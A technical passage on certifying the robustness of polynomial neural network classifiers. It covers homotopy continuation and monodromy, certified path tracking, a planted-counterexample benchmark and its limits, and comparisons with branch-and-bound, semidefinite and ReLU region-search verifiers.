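| Multihomogeneous | 3,072 |
| Polyhedral | 765 |
| Polyhedral after changing axes, six hidden units | 189 |

### Paths that diverge

A diverging path requires extra computation beyond following it, because its coordinates grow without limit as $t$ approaches 1 and the program has to determine whether the endpoint is infinite or just far away. Procedures called endgames handle this last stretch. They also handle paths that end at a multiple solution. For the input $(-2,0)$, two critical points coincide, so two paths end at the same solution.

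A program that abandons a path once any coordinate, including $\lambda$, exceeds a fixed limit could discard the nearest point, because the size of $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the logits. Dividing all the logits by a million leaves the decision boundary unchanged but multiplies every $\lambda$ by a million. Huang and Rodriguez warn that path failures can make their numerical methods underestimate the ED degree, and suggest changing the tolerances or step sizes when this happens.

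Alexandr and colleagues ran into this problem with lightning self-attention. When they followed as many paths as a generic cubic requires, the computation became unstable and lost valid solutions. Whether most of these paths diverge, as they say, depends on the module. With three tokens and embedding dimension 3, a generic cubic requires 1,533 paths. At most 638 are surplus for the largest module, which has ED degree 895, but 1,513 are surplus for the smallest, which has ED degree 20. A polyhedral start doesn't solve this, because the low ED degree comes more from relations among the coefficients than from missing terms.

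### Finding solutions by moving around loops

Monodromy starts from one known critical point of such a module and finds the others by moving the parameters around loops, so it does not need a start system of this kind.

For example, on the parabola $x_2=x_1^2$, a point $(u,u^2)$ is critical for the input $(2,\tfrac12)$ if $u^3=1$, so one critical point is $(1,1)$. If the input's first coordinate moves once around the circle of radius 2 about 0 in the complex plane, while the second stays at $\tfrac12$, the equation becomes $u^3=e^{i\varphi}$, with $\varphi$ increasing from 0 to $2\pi$. The solution that starts at 1 moves continuously to $e^{2\pi i/3}$. The input has returned to its starting value, but the critical point has changed. A second loop leads to the third critical point, and a third loop leads back to $(1,1)$.

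In general, a loop that avoids the exceptional parameters permutes the solutions. *Numerical computation of Galois groups* (2016) follows all the solutions around such loops to compute the permutations. A solver only needs the new solutions found at the ends of the paths. *Solving polynomial systems via homotopy continuation and monodromy* (2016) builds a general framework on this idea and reports that its implementation is competitive with leading polyhedral solvers on systems with few terms.

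The first critical point requires no equation solving. Alexandr and colleagues choose the point first and the input afterwards:

1. Draw a complex point $x_0$, a multiplier $\lambda_0$ and the network's weights at random.
2. Choose the output biases so that $B(x_0)=0$.
3. Set the input to $\xi_0=x_0-\lambda_0\nabla B(x_0)$.

By construction, $x_0$ is on the boundary and $x_0-\xi_0$ is a multiple of the gradient. The solver then moves the weights, biases and input together around loops, follows every solution it has found, and adds any new solutions to the list.

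The weights move too, because moving only the input can miss critical points. Suppose the boundary is a pair of crossing lines with one critical point on each. If only the input moves, each critical point stays on its own line, so a solver that starts from one will never find the other. Moving the output weights around a loop can exchange the two lines, which lets the solver reach the other point.

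The construction of the first solution also shows that the loops can reach every critical point. The values of $x$, $\lambda$, the weights and one output bias are free, and they determine the other bias and the input. The set of all combinations of parameters and a critical point is therefore the graph of a polynomial map, and it remains connected even without the exceptional parameters. *Numerical Elimination* (2026) uses the same argument for a different system and concludes that finitely many loops lead from one solution to all the others.

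The argument doesn't establish how many loops are enough. In practice the solver stops when several loops in a row find no new critical points. This rule is a heuristic, because more loops might still find some. For the parabola, a circle of radius 1 around the starting value 2 doesn't enclose 0, so it returns every critical point to itself. If the solver used only loops like this, it would stop with one of the three critical points.

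Random loops usually do better. Suppose a solver has found 16 of 17 solutions and each loop permutes the 17 uniformly at random. A loop then misses the last solution only if it maps that solution to itself, which has probability $1/17$. The probability that five loops in a row all miss it is below one in a million. But real loops needn't behave like uniform random permutations, so this is only a rough guide.

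Numerical failures matter less here than with a fixed start system, because another loop may lead to the solution that a failed path missed. *Monodromy Solver* (2018) develops a version that works even when many paths fail.

A list of distinct solutions proves only that there are at least that many, although Alexandr and colleagues call the attention counts they obtained this way exact. Direct calculation also gives the counts of 7 and 12, and the others level off where the symmetry of the boundary requires, so a large error is unlikely.

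### Carrying solutions from one input to another

Once a solver has all the critical points for one generic input $\xi$, it can find those for the next input by treating $\xi$ as a parameter and moving it from the first input to the second. Only the equations $x-\xi=\lambda\nabla B(x)$ change, and the number of paths to track equals the ED degree.

Suppose a verifier takes the network with 8 inputs, at least 8 hidden units and cubic activations. It uses a total-degree start to solve the system at a random complex input, then tracks the solutions from there to each of 100 real inputs. For each rival class, the first step follows 19,683 paths and each real input adds 765, for a total of $19{,}683+100\cdot765=96{,}183$. Using a total-degree start for each real input would take 1,968,300 paths.

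The first input should be complex even though the inputs of interest are real. A straight path between two real inputs contains only real inputs, so it must meet the ED discriminant if the number of real critical points differs at its ends. For the parabola, all three critical points collide at the origin when an input moving straight from $(0,1)$ to $(0,0)$ reaches $(0,\tfrac12)$. A straight path from a random complex input avoids the discriminant with probability one, except perhaps at its end.

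Alexandr and colleagues used this method to map the real critical points of their attention module. They started from a real input, so each path must detour through complex inputs to avoid collisions where the number of real critical points changes.

The same method also works when the weights change. A solver can find the critical points once for random complex weights, then follow them as the weights change to those of any trained network with the same architecture. With six hidden units, this takes 189 paths and no change of axes, because generic networks of that architecture have 189 critical points. If the trained network has fewer critical points than a generic one, the surplus paths diverge or end at solutions that aren't isolated.

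Huang and Rodriguez's package also separates the first solve from the later moves. To demonstrate it, they draw 100 random inputs for the ellipse $x_1^2+4x_2^2=4$ and average the number of real critical points. They get 3.41, while an earlier experiment by Draisma and colleagues with 100,000 inputs gave about 3.05. Sampling error doesn't explain the whole difference, because the program must have miscounted for at least one input, even though each has only four complex critical points. The non-real ones come in pairs, so a generic input has an even number of real ones. The total over 100 inputs must then be even too, but an average of 3.41 means a total of 341.

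## How far can the certificate be trusted?

Alexandr and colleagues test their verifier on planted counterexamples, following the design of SoundnessBench. Their networks have 8 inputs, two classes and, as far as the description shows, one hidden layer. The eight settings combine 6 or 10 hidden units, a square or cubic activation, and a radius $\epsilon$ of 0.2 or 0.5.

### The benchmark

For each setting they draw 20 inputs at random from the cube $[-1,1]^8$ and give each a random label. For ten of these inputs they also pick a point in a random direction, at a distance between $0.98\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, and assign it the opposite label. They then train the network to predict the labels of all 20 inputs and to favour the opposite label at the ten planted points by a margin of at least 0.01. A sound verifier must reject the ten inputs with planted counterexamples. It may certify or reject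 the other ten, which help detect a verifier that rejects everything.

The table gives the results, together with the ED degree of a generic network of each size.

| Hidden units | Activation | $\epsilon$ | Rejected, planted | Rejected, others | Mean time (s) | ED degree |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | squares | 0.2 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.045 | 12 |
| 6 | squares | 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.055 | 12 |
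| 10 | squares | 0.2 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.033 | 16 |
| 10 | squares | 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.034 | 16 |
| 6 | cubes | 0.2 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 5.80 | 189 |
| 6 | cubes | 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 5.44 | 189 |
| 10 | cubes | 0.2 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4.61 | 765 |
| 10 | cubes | 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4.46 | 765 |

The verifier rejected all 80 inputs with planted counterexamples. It also rejected 34 of the other 80 and certified the remaining 46.

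Rejections are easier to trust than certificates. The verifier needs only one boundary point within $\epsilon$ to reject an input, and anyone can confirm the rejection by evaluating the logits there. A certificate is correct only if no such point exists, so its reliability depends on every path the solver followed. Alexandr and colleagues describe no independent check of the 46 certificates.

The planted cases test for missing solutions, but not very strictly. The decision boundary lies somewhere between the input and the planted point, possibly much closer to the input. If the solver misses the nearest critical point but finds another one within $\epsilon$, it overstates the radius but still rejects the input, so it passes the test.

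The counterexamples may also be easy to find, so an ordinary attack might have done well here too. Unlike SoundnessBench, the polynomial version doesn't train its models to resist attacks, and 34 of the 80 inputs without a planted counterexample turned out to be non-robust.

Eighty cases are also few for a method that is supposed to give proofs. Even if they were independent, a verifier that wrongly certified 3.6% of such inputs would pass all 80 about one time in twenty. On the 40 cubic cases alone, a verifier with a 7% error rate would pass about as often. The benchmark has no deeper networks, no inputs with more than eight coordinates, no third class and no real data, and Alexandr and colleagues ran no other verifier on it.

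### Why the wider network took less time

With cubic activations, the networks with 10 hidden units have four times as many critical points as those with 6, but the verifier needed about 19% less time for them. The start system probably explains why the time didn't rise with the ED degree. Alexandr and colleagues don't name theirs, but they say it contains the same terms as the target system, which fits a polyhedral start. That is also the default in HomotopyContinuation.jl, the Julia package they used, according to the package's *Choosing a start system*.

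A polyhedral start gives 765 paths to track for either width, and a total-degree start gives 19,683. Whichever start was used, the narrower network has 576 more paths that don't lead to a critical point, and these paths take extra work near the end.

Going from squares to cubes with 10 hidden units multiplies the ED degree by 48 and the time by about 136. Each path probably also takes longer, because a cubic in eight variables has up to 165 terms, compared with at most 45 for a quadratic.

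### What a missing solution does

Alexandr and colleagues call their algorithm exact and promise provably correct certificates "whenever the underlying algebraic problem can be solved". The distance is exact if the arithmetic is exact, the boundary is smooth at the nearest point, and the list of critical points is complete. But the program rounds its numbers and follows each path in finite steps, so it may miss some critical points.

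The certified radius can be far too large if the algorithm misses a candidate. In the two-input example with input $(0,1)$, the two real critical points are at distances 0.105 and 0.969. If the path to the nearer one fails, the algorithm certifies a radius of 0.9. A spurious candidate is safe because it can only make the radius too small.

Path jumping is harder to notice than a failure to track a path, which the tracker can report. In a jump, the tracker takes a step that ends closer to a neighbouring path, the corrector converges to that path, and the tracker continues along it. Two paths then typically arrive at the same solution and another solution is missing. JuliaCon's *Certified homotopy and monodromy computation in Julia* (2026) points out that certifying only the final approximation doesn't reveal a jump, because the endpoint is a genuine solution.

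Homotopy continuation does miss solutions in practice. In a post on the Julia forum, *Homotopy Continuation fails to find all solutions*, a user of the package describes systems with 364 known solutions, of which the solver found only some. Switching from a polyhedral to a total-degree start sometimes added a few. This is one user's report about unusual equations, but the user could detect the problem only because they already knew the correct number of solutions.

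### Proving that a solution exists

Interval arithmetic replaces each number by an interval that contains it. For example, $[1,2]+[3,5]=[4,7]$. The computer rounds lower ends down and upper ends up, so the computed interval always contains the true result. It can be wider than necessary, depending on how the polynomial is written. *Certifying zeros of polynomial systems using interval arithmetic* (Breiding, Rose and Timme, 2020) evaluates $(x+y)z$ for $x$ in $[-1,0]$, $y=1$ and $z$ in $[0,1]$ and gets $[0,1]$, while writing the same polynomial as $xz+yz$ gives $[-1,1]$.

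Krawczyk combined interval arithmetic with Newton's method in 1969. For one equation $F(x)=0$, take an approximate solution $x_0$, an interval $I$ around it, and a number $Y$ close to $1/F'(x_0)$. Then compute

$$K(I)=x_0-Y\,F(x_0)+\bigl(1-Y\,F'(I)\bigr)(I-x_0).$$

This interval contains $x-Y\,F(x)$ for every $x$ in $I$. If $K(I)$ is inside $I$, the map $x\mapsto x-YF(x)$ sends $I$ into itself and therefore has a fixed point, which is a solution of $F=0$. If $1-YF'(I)$ is also below 1 in absolute value, this solution is the only one in $I$.

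The parabola $x_2=x_1^2$ with input $(12,\tfrac{15}{2})$ led to the equation $x_1^3-7x_1-6=0$, and the nearest point has $x_1=3$. Suppose a solver returns 3.01. With $Y=\tfrac1{20}$ and $I=[2.91,\,3.11]$, the test gives

$$K(I)=[2.989,\,3.011],$$

with the ends rounded outwards. This is inside $I$, and $1-YF'(I)$ is at most 0.101 in absolute value, so there is exactly one real solution in the interval. The corresponding distance from the input is between 9.10 and 9.15. A rigorous certificate has to use the lower end, and repeating the test with a smaller interval brings the two ends together.

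With several complex unknowns, boxes replace the intervals and a matrix replaces $Y$. The uniqueness condition then requires the norm of the corresponding matrix to be below $1/\sqrt2$. Breiding, Rose and Timme added this test to HomotopyContinuation.jl as the function `certify`, so Alexandr and colleagues could apply it without switching software. An older program, alphaCertified, uses exact fractions and is several orders of magnitude slower.

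When `certify` accepts a candidate, it proves that a solution is nearby, but a solution may still exist when it doesn't accept one. The test can't succeed at a multiple solution, such as the double critical point for the input $(-2,0)$, because the matrix of partial derivatives is singular there and so no suitable $Y$ exists.

The proof applies to the equations given to the program. If the program first multiplies out the network and rounds the coefficients, it certifies solutions for a slightly different network. Using interval coefficients avoids this. A deployed network also rounds while computing its logits, so its prediction can change just before the input reaches the exact boundary. A certificate for the deployed network must also bound this rounding error.

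### Proving that the list is complete

Certified solutions in separate boxes give a lower bound on the number of solutions. Breiding, Rose and Timme explain that if this equals a known upper bound, it proves that no solution is missing. They certify 3,264 real solutions of a problem from enumerative geometry that has at most 3,264 complex solutions. They also mention the distance from a point to a hypersurface as a problem where the same approach works.

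For a network with one hidden layer, the ED degree formula gives the upper bound. For generic parameters and inputs, this bound is the exact number of solutions. For all others, it bounds the number of regular solutions, those with an invertible matrix of partial derivatives, because a regular solution persists under small changes to the parameters and the input. A verifier run on the benchmark should therefore find 12, 16, 189 or 765 certified solutions. The published results include verdicts and times but not the number of critical points found, so they don't show whether the 46 certificates pass this check.

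If a verifier certifies $N$ regular solutions, where $N$ is the value of the formula, one of them must be a nearest boundary point, so the verifier doesn't have to prove that the parameters are generic. Suppose none of them were. Raising the rival's output bias by a tiny amount $c$ moves the boundary from $B=0$ to $B=c$. For almost every $c$, the new boundary has no singular points, so its nearest point is a critical point. Shifting the input very slightly towards that point makes the point a regular solution. This solution is close to a nearest point of the old boundary, and the $N$ old solutions have barely moved, so it isn't one of them. The modified network then has $N+1$ regular solutions, which is more than its architecture allows.

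If the verifier certifies fewer than $N$ solutions, it may have lost a path, or the parameters or the input may be exceptional. It should then return "unknown" or try again. For an exceptional input, the verifier can certify a radius at another input a distance $\delta$ away and subtract $\delta$. By the triangle inequality, the result is a valid radius for the original input and at most $2\delta$ below the true one.

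This check isn't available for every architecture. For the network $(3,[3,2])$ with squares, the general bound is 52 but the computed ED degree is 36, so certifying 36 solutions doesn't rule out others. For lightning self-attention, the only counts come from monodromy, and these are lower bounds.

### Certifying the paths

A certified tracker proves that it stays on the same path. It encloses the path in a chain of boxes and shows that each box contains exactly one solution for every value of $t$ in the corresponding step.

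The cubic homotopy $H(z,t)=z^3-4tz^2+8tz-1-7t$ has a real root that starts at $z=1$ when $t=0$. For the step from $t=0$ to $t=0.1$, we use the interval $[0.8,\,1.2]$ and $Y=\tfrac13$. At $z=1$, $H=-3t$, and the derivative $3z^2+8t(1-z)$ stays between 1.76 and 4.48 during the step. Krawczyk's test, applied with $t$ as the interval $[0,\,0.1]$, gives $[0.901,\,1.199]$, which is inside $[0.8,\,1.2]$. The interval $[0.8,\,1.2]$ therefore contains exactly one real root for every $t$ in the step. The next interval has to contain the same root at $t=0.1$.

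Earlier certified methods relied mostly on Smale's alpha theory, which derives a guarantee for Newton's method from derivatives at a single point. *Certified homotopy tracking using the Krawczyk method* (Duff and Lee, 2024) notes that the best-known of these methods suited total-degree start systems with dense polynomials. Duff and Lee's own method works for general parameter homotopies, including those that carry critical points from one input or network to another. *A priori bounds for certified Krawczyk homotopy tracking* (Lee, 2025) proves the first bound on the number of steps such a tracker needs, in terms of a weighted length of the path. The 2026 JuliaCon talk presents a Julia package, still under development, for certified tracking.

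When the total number of solutions is known, a robustness certificate needs only the set of endpoints, so it doesn't matter if two paths swap places. If the tracker jumps between paths and loses a solution, the count falls short and the verifier returns "unknown". A certified tracker would prevent these jumps and so produce fewer "unknown" results.

Certified tracking doesn't fully make up for not knowing the number of solutions. If the start system has too many solutions, some paths diverge, and no chain of bounded boxes can enclose a diverging path up to $t=1$. With monodromy, certified loops prove how the known solutions are permuted, but not that the solver has found every solution.

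Exact elimination can count the solutions for an individual small network. In a 2026 conference abstract, Demin, Katsamaki and Rouillier describe software that simplifies a system by elimination and then isolates its real solutions with interval arithmetic.

If the network has two inputs, one can also enclose the decision boundary itself, which is a curve. *Certified algebraic curve projections by path tracking* (2025) adapts certified tracking to real curves. Boxes around the whole boundary would give a lower bound on the distance directly, provided that the tracker starts on every separate piece of the curve.

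### Which solutions are real?

A complete list of solutions doesn't help if the verifier discards the nearest point as non-real. Alexandr and colleagues don't give the tolerance for deciding which solutions count as real. A tolerance that is too large lets in non-real solutions and can shrink the radius, while one that is too small can remove a real solution and make the certificate wrong.

The risk is greatest where critical points merge. In the running example, three of them merge at the nearest point when the input is at about $(-1.67,\,0.09)$. Errors of $10^{-16}$ in the equations can shift a triple solution by the cube root, about $5\times10^{-6}$, and give it an imaginary part. A solver that accepts only solutions with imaginary parts below $10^{-6}$ could then discard all three and return the remaining critical point, which is on the far branch at a distance of 1.62, when the true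 distance is 0.92.

The test also includes the multiplier $\lambda$. Scaling the logits down enlarges $\lambda$ and its rounding errors, so a point on the boundary can fail the test because of $\lambda$ alone.

Interval arithmetic makes the tolerance unnecessary. Non-real solutions come in conjugate pairs, so if a box is symmetric under conjugation and contains exactly one solution, that solution is real. If a box contains no real points, its solution isn't real. `certify` can prove that a solution is real even when the approximation it starts from isn't. If neither can be proved, the safe choice is to keep the candidate and use the smallest distance from the input to the real parts of points in its box.

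### A boundary with a cusp

The nearest point can also be missing because it isn't a solution of the Lagrange equations at all, as at the cusp of the curve $x_2^2=x_1^3$. A small cubic network can have this curve as its boundary. Let its three hidden units compute $x_1$, $x_2+1$ and $x_2-1$ before cubing, and choose output weights and biases so that

$$B=\tfrac16(x_2+1)^3-\tfrac16(x_2-1)^3-x_1^3-\tfrac13=x_2^2-x_1^3 .$$

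At the input $(-1,0)$, $B=1$, and the nearest boundary point is the cusp at the origin, at distance 1. Just past the cusp, for example at $(0.01,\,0)$, $B$ is negative and the prediction changes.

The Lagrange equations for this input are

$$x_1+1=-3\lambda x_1^2,\qquad x_2=2\lambda x_2,\qquad x_2^2=x_1^3 .$$

If $x_2=0$, the last equation gives $x_1=0$, and the first becomes $1=0$. So $x_2\ne0$ and $\lambda=\tfrac12$, which leads to

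$$3x_1^2+2x_1+2=0,\qquad x_1=\frac{-1\pm i\sqrt5}{3}.$$

Each value of $x_1$ gives two values of $x_2$, so there are four solutions and none is real. Algorithm 1 starts with an infinite radius, finds no real endpoint to lower it, and certifies the input at every radius.

Comparing the number of critical points with the formula would catch this error. The formula gives nine for a generic network with two inputs, three hidden units and cubic activations, but here there are only four.

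Choosing a different input doesn't necessarily help. *Voronoi Cells of Varieties* (2018) shows that the cusp is the nearest point on this curve to every input in a two-dimensional convex region bounded by a quartic curve. At $(-26,18)$, on the edge of that region, the cusp and the smooth point $(4,8)$ are equally near.

Other singular points behave differently. *Voronoi Cells in Metric Algebraic Geometry of Plane Curves* (2019) compares them using curves of the form

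$$(x_1^2+x_2^2-x_1)^2=a^2(x_1^2+x_2^2).$$

For $a=1.5$ the origin is an isolated point of the curve, and for $a=1$ it is a cusp. In both cases it is the nearest point on the curve for a two-dimensional region of inputs. For $a=0.5$ the curve crosses itself at the origin, and the origin is then the nearest point only for an input at the origin itself. So the crossing lines that appear in the two-input network when the output biases are equal are harmless in this respect.

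The direct repair is to add the singular points, where $B=0$ and $\nabla B=0$, to the list of candidates. For the cusp these equations are $x_2^2=x_1^3$, $3x_1^2=0$ and $2x_2=0$. Their only solution is the origin, so the corrected radius is 1. If the singular points form a curve or a larger set, as they do on a cylinder over a cusp, the verifier has to solve another projection problem to find the nearest one.

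Generic output biases rule out singular points, but a nearly singular boundary can still cause numerical problems. Replacing $B=0$ by $B=10^{-12}$ turns the cusp into a smooth bend with its nearest point at $(-0.0001,\,0)$. This point does solve the Lagrange equations, but with $\lambda\approx-3.3\times10^7$, and a tracker could wrongly classify such a large value as divergence.

A larger shift avoids both problems but makes the radius slightly less accurate. Along the segment from the input to any tie, $B$ falls continuously from its positive value at the input to zero, so it reaches any smaller positive value $c$ before the tie. The distance to the set $B=c$ is therefore a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, and for all but finitely many $c$ that set has no singular points. In the cusp example, $c=0.001$ gives a radius of 0.9 with $\lambda=-30$, and $c=10^{-6}$ gives 0.99 with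 $\lambda=-3300$. The shifted equations still have only seven critical points for this input, rather than nine, because the special weights send the other two to infinity. A verifier that relies on the formula would therefore return "unknown" even though the radius is correct.

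## How does the method compare with other verifiers?

Alexandr and colleagues ran no other verifier on their benchmark, so their timings don't show whether the algebraic method is faster than the alternatives. The published methods also solve different problems. Some certify a box of inputs and others a Euclidean ball. Some compute the robustness radius, while others check one radius per run.

### Branch and bound with a convex lower bound

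The closest alternative is VPN, the branch-and-bound verifier that Abad Rocamora and colleagues built for their factorised polynomial networks. It lets every pixel change by up to $\epsilon$ within the valid range of pixel values, so the permitted inputs form a box $l_i\le z_i\le u_i$. For each rival class, VPN needs a lower bound on the margin $g$ over this box. Since $g$ can have many local minima, VPN minimises a different function:

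$$g_\alpha(z)=g(z)+\alpha\sum_{i}(z_i-l_i)(z_i-u_i).$$

No product in the sum is positive inside the box, so $g_\alpha$ is never larger than $g$ there. The sum also raises every eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives by $2\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is large enough to make them all non-negative throughout the box, $g_\alpha$ is convex and gradient descent finds its global minimum. A positive minimum certifies the box against that rival. VPN also runs projected gradient descent on $g$ itself to look for a counterexample. If VPN neither certifies the box nor finds a counterexample, it cuts the box in half across its widest side and repeats both steps on each half.

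To choose $\alpha$, VPN bounds every second derivative by interval arithmetic. It combines the bounds into one matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is at most that of any second-derivative matrix in the box. It sets $\alpha$ to half this matrix's spectral radius, which is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. For a 96-by-96-pixel colour image, the matrix has about 764 million entries, but VPN can use the network's factorised form to multiply the matrix by a vector without storing it.

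The two-input network shows how much the choice of $\alpha$ matters. At the input $(-2,0)$ it predicts the second class. If each coordinate may change by up to 0.9, the smallest margin is 0.47, at the corner $(-1.1,\,0.9)$, so the network is robust over this box. The second-derivative matrix of the margin has eigenvalues $-6.18$ and $16.18$, so $\alpha=3.09$ is enough to make $g_\alpha$ convex, and its minimum is then exactly 0.47. VPN's rule instead uses the spectral radius, 16.18, which gives $\alpha=8.09$ and lowers the bound to $-3.6$, so VPN would have to split the box. It could discard the half with $x_1\le-2$ immediately, because the margin there is at least 15.7 and the added term lowers it by at most 8.2.

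With $n$ inputs, the added term can lower the margin by up to $\alpha n\epsilon^2$. Halving the range of one input removes only three quarters of that input's share, and halving the range of all 784 pixels in a digit image would create $2^{784}$ boxes. VPN can therefore succeed on images only if the first few bounds are almost good enough, which is more likely when $\epsilon$ is small.

VPN is sound and complete in exact arithmetic, but errors in two of its steps could make it certify robustness falsely. It estimates the spectral radius with the power method, which approaches the true value from below, and minimizes $g_\alpha$ by gradient descent, which approaches the minimum from above. A rigorous implementation has to add a margin for both errors.

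### What VPN has certified

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested VPN on handwritten digits (MNIST, 784 inputs), small colour photographs (CIFAR10, 3,072 inputs) and larger ones (STL10, 27,648 inputs). The table gives results for convolutional polynomial networks. Verified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and VPN certifies. The upper bound also includes correctly classified images that VPN could neither certify nor reject within the time limit.

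| Data | Degree | $\epsilon$ | Accuracy | Verified | Upper bound | Time (s) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 4 | 0.015 | 98.6% | 96.3% | 96.4% | 50 |
| MNIST | 4 | 0.026 | 98.6% | 92.9% | 94.8% | 69 |
| CIFAR10 | 2 | 1/255 | 63.5% | 44.4% | 44.6% | 136 |
| CIFAR10 | 4 | 1/255 | 62.6% | 45.5% | 46.7% | 275 |
| CIFAR10 | 4 | 2/255 | 62.6% | 16.5% | 30.5% | 224 |
| STL10 | 4 | 1/255 | 38.1% | 21.7% | 21.9% | 2,481 |

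VPN determines whether the network is robust for almost every image at the smaller radii. Doubling $\epsilon$ for the degree-4 network on CIFAR10 raises the share of undecided images from about 1% to 14%.

Most of this success comes from the convex bound. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues replaced it with plain interval arithmetic, the verifier certified no images. With DeepT-Fast, which encloses the possible values in zonotopes (symmetric polytopes), it certified 59.7% of the digits at $\epsilon=0.026$, compared with 92.9% with the convex bound.

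They also compared VPN with Gurobi, a commercial solver that can globally minimise quadratic functions, on degree-2 networks with 16 hidden units. In the four settings where both programs reached a verdict on every image, they certified and rejected the same numbers of images. For example, on CIFAR10 at $\epsilon=1/255$, both certified 277 and rejected 183. VPN took about 1 second and Gurobi about 250. Agreement between two complete methods is better evidence for the certificates than the algebraic benchmark, because it tests the certified inputs as well as the rejected ones.

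VPN is limited mainly by the degree of the network. Abad Rocamora and colleagues write that it does not scale to high-degree networks and is far from verifying the best deep polynomial networks.

### Semidefinite relaxation for quadratic logits

For polynomials of degree 2 there is a method that doesn't split the box. Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, consider a perturbation $z$ whose entries are at most $\delta$ in absolute value. Let $z^\top Az+b^\top z+c$ be the rival's logit minus that of the predicted class. The prediction is safe if the maximum of this expression is negative. They replace each number $z_i$ by a vector $u_i$, add a unit vector $u_0$, and solve

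$$\text{maximise}\quad\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,u_i\cdot u_j+\sum_i b_i\,u_i\cdot u_0+c\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \|u_i\|^2\le\delta^2 .$$

Every permitted perturbation corresponds to vectors $u_i=z_iu_0$ that give the same value, so the new maximum is at least as large as the original. If the new maximum is negative, it certifies the input. The new problem is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that algorithms can solve to any accuracy in polynomial time.

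If the maximum is positive, the algorithm turns each vector $u_i$ back into a number by adding $u_i\cdot u_0$ to the product of a random normal vector with the rest of $u_i$. The resulting perturbation attains the relaxed maximum on average, but its entries can exceed $\delta$. Awasthi and colleagues prove that with high probability the algorithm either certifies $\delta$ or finds a counterexample with entries at most $C\delta\sqrt{\log n}$, where $C$ is a constant. They consider a much better factor unlikely in polynomial time, because it would improve on the best known algorithm for maximising a quadratic form over vectors of plus and minus ones, a well-studied problem.

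For quadratic margins, this semidefinite relaxation is at least as tight as VPN's bound on the same box. By convex duality, minimising $g_\alpha$ over the box is equivalent to choosing multipliers for the constraints $\|u_i\|^2\le\delta^2$, with each multiplier at least $\alpha$. The semidefinite program finds the best multipliers without that restriction.

The relaxation is exact if some optimal vectors $u_i$ are all multiples of $u_0$, since they then describe a real perturbation. This condition can fail over a box, where checking robustness exactly is NP-hard, but it always holds over a Euclidean ball. A semidefinite program with $m$ equations and a bounded feasible set has an optimal solution of some rank $r$ with $r(r+1)/2\le m$. A ball needs only two equations, one for the length of $u_0$ and one for the total squared length of the other vectors. The rank is therefore 1, so all the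 vectors are multiples of $u_0$.

Whether the problem is hard depends on the norm. For a network with one hidden layer of squaring units, robustness within a Euclidean ball can be certified in polynomial time, either by solving a semidefinite program or by checking at most $2n$ critical points.

The semidefinite program also produces a proof that anyone can check. For the two-input network at $(-2,0)$, write $a=x_1+2$ and $b=x_2$ for the two changes. Then

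$$f_2-f_1=3.5\,(1.44-a^2-b^2)+\tfrac12(2a+b-2)^2+\tfrac{19}{2}\bigl(a-\tfrac{22}{19}\bigr)^2+r,$$

with $r\approx0.223$. Within distance 1.2 of the input the first term isn't negative, and squares never are, so the second class leads by at least 0.22. Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms the certificate without relying on the program that found it. For a quadratic margin, such an identity exists at every radius below the true one, which here is about 1.2265.

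### Sums of squares for higher degrees

The same kind of proof works for higher degrees if the number 3.5 becomes a polynomial. One looks for polynomials $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$, both sums of squares, and a positive number $r$ such that the boundary polynomial satisfies

$$B=\sigma_0+\sigma_1\,\bigl(\epsilon^2-\|x-\xi\|^2\bigr)+r .$$

By Putinar's theorem, these polynomials exist whenever $B$ is positive on the whole ball, but their degrees may be high. A semidefinite program can search for them under any fixed limit on the degrees. Raising the limit step by step gives the sum-of-squares hierarchy.

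These programs are too large to use with many inputs. For cubic logits, even the lowest level needs a matrix with one row for each monomial of degree at most 2, which is 45 rows for eight inputs, as in the algebraic benchmark, and 308,505 for a 784-pixel image. On the small networks, a successful search would confirm a homotopy certificate without a complete list of critical points, but a failed search at a low level would be inconclusive.

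### Searching the regions of a ReLU network

The decision boundary of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces. The network divides the input space into polytopes. Within each one, no hidden unit switches between zero and its linear part, so every logit is an affine function. Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, compute the exact distance to the boundary by searching these polytopes in order.

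The GeoCert algorithm starts with the region that contains the input and puts its faces in a queue, sorted by distance from the input. It repeatedly removes the nearest face. If that face is part of the decision boundary, its distance is the robustness radius. Otherwise GeoCert crosses the face and adds the faces of the next region to the queue.

Suppose the logit difference is

$$B=1-\max\{x_1,0\}-4\max\{x_2,0\}$$

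and the input is $(-0.5,\,-1)$. The regions are the four quadrants. GeoCert crosses $x_1=0$ at distance 0.5 and finds a piece of the boundary at distance 1.5. It crosses $x_2=0$ at distance 1 and finds another at distance 1.25. Two faces of the last quadrant are only 1.118 away, so GeoCert has to explore that quadrant too, where the boundary is 1.346 away. The nearest face left in the queue is then the one at 1.25, which is the radius.

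GeoCert removes faces in order of distance, so it can stop at any time and return the distance of the last face removed as a lower bound on the radius. A partial run of homotopy continuation gives only upper bounds.

GeoCert can restrict the search to valid images, and it works for boxes as well as balls. It can also start from a better lower bound by using a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the margin changes. A face where the margin is large must be far from the boundary, so GeoCert can search it later.

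Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on small networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. The table gives averages over 128 images, using Euclidean distance, for a network with two hidden layers of 20 units.

| Method | Radius or lower bound | Time (s) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GeoCert | 1.607 (exact) | 21.9 |
| Mixed-integer programming | 1.607 (exact) | 5.8 |
| Fast-Lip | 1.319 (lower bound) | 0.013 |

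Mixed-integer programming represents each ReLU's two states by a variable that is 0 or 1. It was faster than GeoCert here, but with a third hidden layer of 20 units neither exact method finished within five minutes. When time ran out, GeoCert had higher lower bounds in all five published examples, such as 2.251 compared with 2.0. This is partly because the mixed-integer program tested only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on.

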